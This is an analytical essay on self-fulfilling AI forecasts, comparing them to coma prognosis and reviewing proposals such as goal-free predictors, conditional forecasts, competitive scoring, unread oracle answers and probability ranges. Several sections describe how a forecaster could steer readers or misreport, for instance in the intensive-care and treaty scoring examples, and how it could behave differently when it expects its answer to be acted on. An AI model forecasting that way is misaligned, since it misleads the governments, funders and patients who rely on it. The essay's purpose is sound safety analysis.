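A forecast that a treaty between two governments will fail is easier to fulfil than a forecast that it will succeed, because either government can block the treaty but both must agree to conclude it. Similarly, doctors in intensive care can ensure a patient's death by stopping treatment, but they cannot ensure recovery by continuing it. Companies often have as much control over their own projects as doctors have over a ventilator. If a board reads that a product has a 5% chance of success, it can bring about the predicted failure by cancelling the product the same day.

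Researchers found the errors of coma tests by following hundreds of patients with the same clinical sign, which nobody can do for AI treaties because there aren't hundreds to follow. But a company that consults a forecaster about hundreds of loans or projects could use most of the hospitals' methods.

A hospital can learn within a year whether its patients recovered, but by the time anyone knows whether there will be a treaty, developers will probably have replaced the forecaster several times. Later versions may have been trained on news of a campaign that the original forecaster helped to end.

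**Lost evidence.** Doctors cannot revive a patient who has died, but funders can restart a campaign they dropped, although the staff may have left and the political moment may have passed. Companies sometimes get better evidence than doctors or funders, because a rival may launch a product much like the one the board cancelled, and that product's sales give some idea of what the board gave up.

A prognostic score adds up facts about the patient and includes nothing about the doctor. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text how funders and officials behave, so it may be able to estimate how they would react to a forecast of 1% or 6%. This could make its advice more useful, but it could also let the model steer outcomes in ways that the Brier score can reward, which no clinical score could do.

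### Why removing a forecaster's goals is not enough

Some researchers hope to prevent steering by building forecasters that have no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, called Scientist AI. Its predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and nothing in its training rewards it for what happens after people read its answers. The records distinguish facts from claims, so that "a newspaper reported X" does not count as proof of X. Separate software withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of a specified harm.

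The clinical evidence suggests that a forecaster without goals could still do serious damage. A brain haemorrhage score is a sum of points, and a missing reflex is an observation. Neither has goals, yet doctors who relied on such evidence almost certainly stopped treating some patients who would have recovered. This required only a mistaken forecast, a doctor who believed it, and a decision to stop treatment, which hid the mistake by making the forecast come true.

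An experiment shows the same thing with software that made no predictions. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet 41% of participants took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined its contents. Naito and Shirado estimate that this shift reduced earnings by 11–43% across two of their studies, depending on what the system predicted.

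In a later study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. The system always predicted "only Box B" for some people and "both boxes" for the others. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because people in the "both boxes" group kept finding Box B empty and more of them learned to take both. That was a sensible response to the payoffs, but anyone who saw only the accuracy figures might think the software had improved. The stakes were a few dollars, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how large the effect would be in government or business.

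Bengio and colleagues do not claim to solve this problem. Their safety argument covers hidden goals that arise within the predictor. It does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or from people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor. They also measure safety against what the records support, which may differ from the truth.

Their strongest argument is that a serious catastrophe would take many errors that fit together, and that training a predictor without rewarding it for the consequences of its forecasts gives no reason to expect such a pattern. This is plausible for a plot against the system's operators, but in medicine errors lined up without a plot. Many hospitals trusted the same tests, and withdrawing treatment hid the tests' overly pessimistic errors everywhere. A predictor that learned accurately from those records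 could repeat the errors while doing exactly what it was trained to do. The safety check might also miss them, because it relies on the same predictor. If nobody with a certain sign recovers in the records, the predictor will predict little harm from a forecast that leads doctors to stop treatment.

An ideal reasoner would recognise that a death after treatment is withdrawn reveals little about the chance of recovery, and would remain uncertain. Distinguishing facts from claims should also help, since a published error rate would count only as a claim. But an ideal reasoner still needs to know when and why treatment stopped, and few coma studies report even how often doctors withdrew it. News archives are unlikely to be a better record of which campaigns ended because of a forecast.

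Removing goals from AI forecasters is still worthwhile because it addresses a danger that clinical scores never posed, that a predictor might steer outcomes toward its own ends. But forecasts can still fulfil themselves, and people still have to make some of the decisions. If funders would continue a treaty campaign after reading a 6% forecast but give up after reading 1%, both forecasts are self-consistent. Bengio and colleagues propose that the software around the predictor choose between such forecasts using written criteria that others can audit, such as a preference for less predicted harm. Whoever writes those criteria therefore helps decide whether the campaign survives. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that systems which steer outcomes place new responsibilities on developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers.

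### The case for influential forecasts

A forecast that changed nothing would be useless to a government. Perdomo calls the influence of social predictions "a feature, not a bug", since we predict illness to cure it and poverty to reduce it. The Taiwanese trial of electrocardiogram alerts supports this view, because fewer patients died when doctors saw the warnings. The aim should be to keep the useful influence while making mistakes easier to find.

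Perdomo also answers an old doubt that public forecasts can be accurate. In 1954, economists proved that a forecast can remain correct after people react to it, but they did not explain how to find one efficiently. Perdomo's method adapts algorithms that stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast and picks the outcome that makes it look worst. Ordinary readers cannot be harder to handle than that opponent, however abruptly they react. The forecaster runs the algorithm for many rounds, keeps the rule it used in each, and answers new questions with one of these rules, chosen at random.

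The guarantee depends on having many outcomes to learn from, and halving the error takes about four times as many. The proof also assumes that the mix of cases stays the same and that each forecast affects only its own case. A lender with thousands of customers might come close to these conditions, but the treaty provides only one outcome. A forecast can also be accurate without being beneficial, as the two cancer centres showed.

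Optimists also expect rival forecasters to correct one another. This should expose ordinary mistakes and political bias, but not a mistaken forecast that has fulfilled itself. Alexander suggests that hundreds of AI systems could bet against each other in prediction markets, so that people could trust whichever system wins the others' money, or simply use the market price. But a system that correctly estimated that the campaign could raise the treaty's chance to 6% would lose money by betting on 6% after the campaign had collapsed, because the true chance would by then be 1%.

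Another protection is that people may ignore the forecasts, as Alexander did with the treaty numbers. But he suspects that people will find a precise probability more convincing from a machine than from a person. The evidence on this is mixed. In Naito and Shirado's tests of hypothetical choices, such as whether to accept a job interview, AI predictions shifted people's decisions, but human experts' predictions shifted them somewhat more.

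### A forecast for each possible action

Conditional forecasts are the AI counterpart of prediction under intervention. Funders would see that the treaty has a 6% chance if the campaign continues and a 1% chance if it stops, instead of a single number. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, explains that if a forecast can affect the outcome only through the reader's action, specifying the action removes the forecast's influence, and a correct forecast always exists. In the paper's Covid-19 example, no single probability of many infections could be right, but a pair of forecasts could be, one predicting many infections without social distancing and the other predicting few with it.

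The condition is hard to meet. If Chinese officials also read the forecast and lose interest, it affects the treaty independently of the funders. A forecast that specifies only what the funders do could then still change its own accuracy.

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may also misreport. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hypothetical intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted mortality is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the unit asks for a single number, any forecast above 70% turns out far too high because it triggers the care. The best-scoring forecast is therefore exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without care that would save most of them.

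Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care does not remove the incentive. Suppose the forecaster predicts that mortality is 90% without extra care and even higher with it. The unit withholds the care, and the accurate 90% forecast gets an expected Brier score of 0.09. Nobody can test the false forecast about extra care because the unit never provides it. Honest forecasts would have led the unit to provide the care, and the expected score would have been worse, at 0.16. In the treaty example, the expected score is 0.056 if the campaign continues and 0.010 if it stops, so a forecaster could improve its score by claiming that the campaign makes no difference.

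Researchers have proposed several ways to restore honesty:

- **Reward good results.** Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster can be paid mainly according to how well things turn out for the reader, with a small bonus for accuracy. This requires the reader to write down what counts as a good result, which is hard for a government.
- **Ignore how unpredictable the outcome was.** They also suggest scoring only the gap between the forecast and the true probability. Estimating that gap takes at least two outcomes for each action, so the method could work for loans but not for a single treaty.
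- **Make forecasters compete.** Hudson would score each forecaster on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. Steering the reader towards a predictable outcome makes the rivals' task easier too, so the advantage cancels out.

Hudson tested competition between predictors in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Without competition, the predictors became more accurate about whichever action the user chose but less accurate overall, because they influenced the choice. Competition improved accuracy for all actions and led to better results for the user. It also reduced steering that a model had already learned.

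However, Hudson's proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In reality, rivals may share the same mistakes. Most AI forecasters run on similar general-purpose models, so the agreement between 1% and 2.2% may reflect similar training more than independent judgement. Doctors at different hospitals also agreed while relying on the same flawed studies.

Even an honest forecaster would have to extrapolate to reach the 6%, because no past example shows how an AI treaty fares after a well-funded campaign. The pneumonia records had a similar gap, since they could not show how patients with asthma would do at home.

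The reasons behind an action can also distort a conditional forecast. Alexander describes a forecaster that rates the Democrats' chances higher if they nominate a socialist. The Democrats might nominate one mainly during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the governing party anyway. The forecast could be accurate but still be bad advice about whom to nominate. Matched studies of coma have the same weakness. After seeing a draft of Alexander's article, FutureSearch added an option to ask explicitly about the effect of an action, but the forecaster still has to estimate that effect from the same evidence.

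### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose an AI version of withholding test results from doctors. Occasionally, at random, nobody reads the system's answer, and software scores it once the outcome is known. When people read the answer, the system gets no reward. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

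One experiment tested the idea on 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. If investors read it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if investors read a forecast of 6. After training, the system's forecasts were almost perfectly accurate when nobody read them, but still wrong when investors did.

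Heitzig objects that such a system describes the wrong world, since anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise is false. This criticism is fair if an investor wants to know what profit to expect, but it matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that defeat themselves. For that purpose, we need a forecast of what will happen if nobody responds. For the treaty, this forecast would be 6% if the campaign would have continued without any forecast, and funders could use that as a baseline.

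The record of withheld test results suggests that hiding one test does not help much if doctors stop treatment because of another. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn that if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second system, the first system's forecast no longer describes a world without forecasts. Several commercial forecasters are available, so a government that hid FutureSearch's answer could easily get Preseen's. Competition among forecasters helps to expose ordinary errors, but it also makes this method of hiding answers harder to use.

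Withholding a result also helps only if someone still tries the option. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if doctors test the treatment when no one reads the answer. In medicine, hiding results has produced more accurate estimates of error rates, but there is no direct evidence that it improves patients' outcomes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal limits the system to a short list of safe answers, so that it cannot persuade readers with a long message. This would offer little protection here, because "1%" is already a very short answer. They consider this design least suitable for questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely event likely.

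### Ranges instead of single numbers

Heitzig would let the forecaster influence events but stop it from choosing among self-consistent answers. The forecaster would report a range of probabilities according to a fixed mathematical rule. The range has to remain correct even if the reader acts on only part of it.

In simple cases, the range runs from the probability without a forecast to the probability at which repeated forecasts would settle. Suppose the treaty has a 6% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. A forecast of 6% discourages some funders and lowers the chance to 4%, a forecast of 4% lowers it to 3%, and further updates bring it down towards 2%. The forecaster would then report 2–6%.

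The range can be too wide to be useful. In Heitzig's startup example, a range that includes every self-consistent forecast runs from 10% to 90%. A narrower range leaves out the optimistic forecasts, and people have to decide which range to use. The calculation also depends on how readers would react to answers the forecaster never gives, which nobody observes. Hospitals likewise can't observe how patients would have responded to treatments they did not receive.

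The clinical counterpart of Heitzig's range is the indeterminate category, which reflects inconclusive evidence. The range instead measures how much the answer itself could change the outcome, so it could be narrow and still wrong if the forecaster learned from bad data.

The clinical record also shows that admitting uncertainty is not enough, since doctors often stopped treatment even when the prognosis was uncertain. A probability range for the treaty would offer little protection if funders looked only at its lower end. To make ranges affect decisions, Heitzig suggests comparing the upper end of the range of possible harm with a safety limit, and then acting, refraining or deferring. Funders could similarly agree to end the campaign only if the highest probability in the range was below a limit they had set in advance.

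### Waiting before irreversible decisions

Of the clinical remedies, waiting has the strongest evidence of saving lives, although that evidence does not come from randomised trials. A funder could similarly respond to a first pessimistic forecast by reviewing the campaign before deciding whether to close it. Meanwhile, it could freeze hiring or delay new grants, both easy to reverse, but dismissing the engineers who understand the verification technology would be much harder to undo.

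The length of the wait should depend on when new evidence will arrive. Treaty forecasts have no equivalent of the 72-hour rule for coma, but it might make sense to wait for a test of the verification technology or for the next round of talks. Asking the same forecaster again a week later would add almost no information.

The main objection to waiting is that it can also close off options, as happens in intensive care when the "window of opportunity for death" closes. A government that waits for better evidence may miss a chance to negotiate, and a company that waits may spend its last money on a failing product. A waiting rule therefore needs a limit on how much can be lost by waiting, and exceptions for emergencies.

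### Which lessons transfer

Which clinical lessons apply depends more on the number of similar decisions than on whether a government or a company reads the forecast. The table sorts the lessons by that number.

| Clinical lesson | Many similar decisions, such as loans | One-off decisions, such as the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A good record does not show that acting on the forecasts was harmless | Transfers | Transfers |
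| Record each forecast and what people did in response | Transfers | Transfers |
| Wait before irreversible steps | Transfers | Transfers if new evidence is likely |
| Forecast the result of each action | Transfers if people have tried each action | Transfers weakly |
| Say openly when the outcome is uncertain | Transfers weakly | Transfers weakly |
| Hide some forecasts, or randomise who sees them | Transfers | Fails |
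| Expect hidden errors to be pessimistic | Fails | Fails |
| Assume that the predictor takes no account of its readers | Fails | Fails |

A large company could probably afford to test a forecaster by randomisation. If the forecaster gives each of 200 proposed projects a 5% chance of success, and the company would normally cancel them all, it could instead go ahead with 20 chosen at random. About one of the 20 should succeed if the forecasts are right, and about four if the true chance is 20%. Four successes would give the company good reason to distrust the forecaster. A government cannot do this with a treaty, but it can keep a dated record of the forecast, who read it and which plans changed. If no treaty is signed, later researchers would then at least know whether the government had already stopped trying to get one.

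Hidden errors in coma care are mostly pessimistic, but those in AI forecasts can be either optimistic or pessimistic. Investors who believe an optimistic forecast may give a weak company enough money to succeed, at the expense of better ones. A government that expects a rival to attack may arm itself and alarm the rival into attacking.

The last row of the table also affects how we test AI forecasters. A hospital can run a simple score silently, without showing doctors the results, and be confident that the numbers would be the same if doctors saw them. A language model might give a different answer if it can infer that someone will act on it. Developers could check for this by asking the same question several times, sometimes adding that a government will read the answer and sometimes that nobody will. A difference would show that silent tests cannot be trusted to measure how the forecaster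 behaves in use. It would not prove that the model was steering the outcome, since an honest forecast should also change if publishing it would change the outcome.
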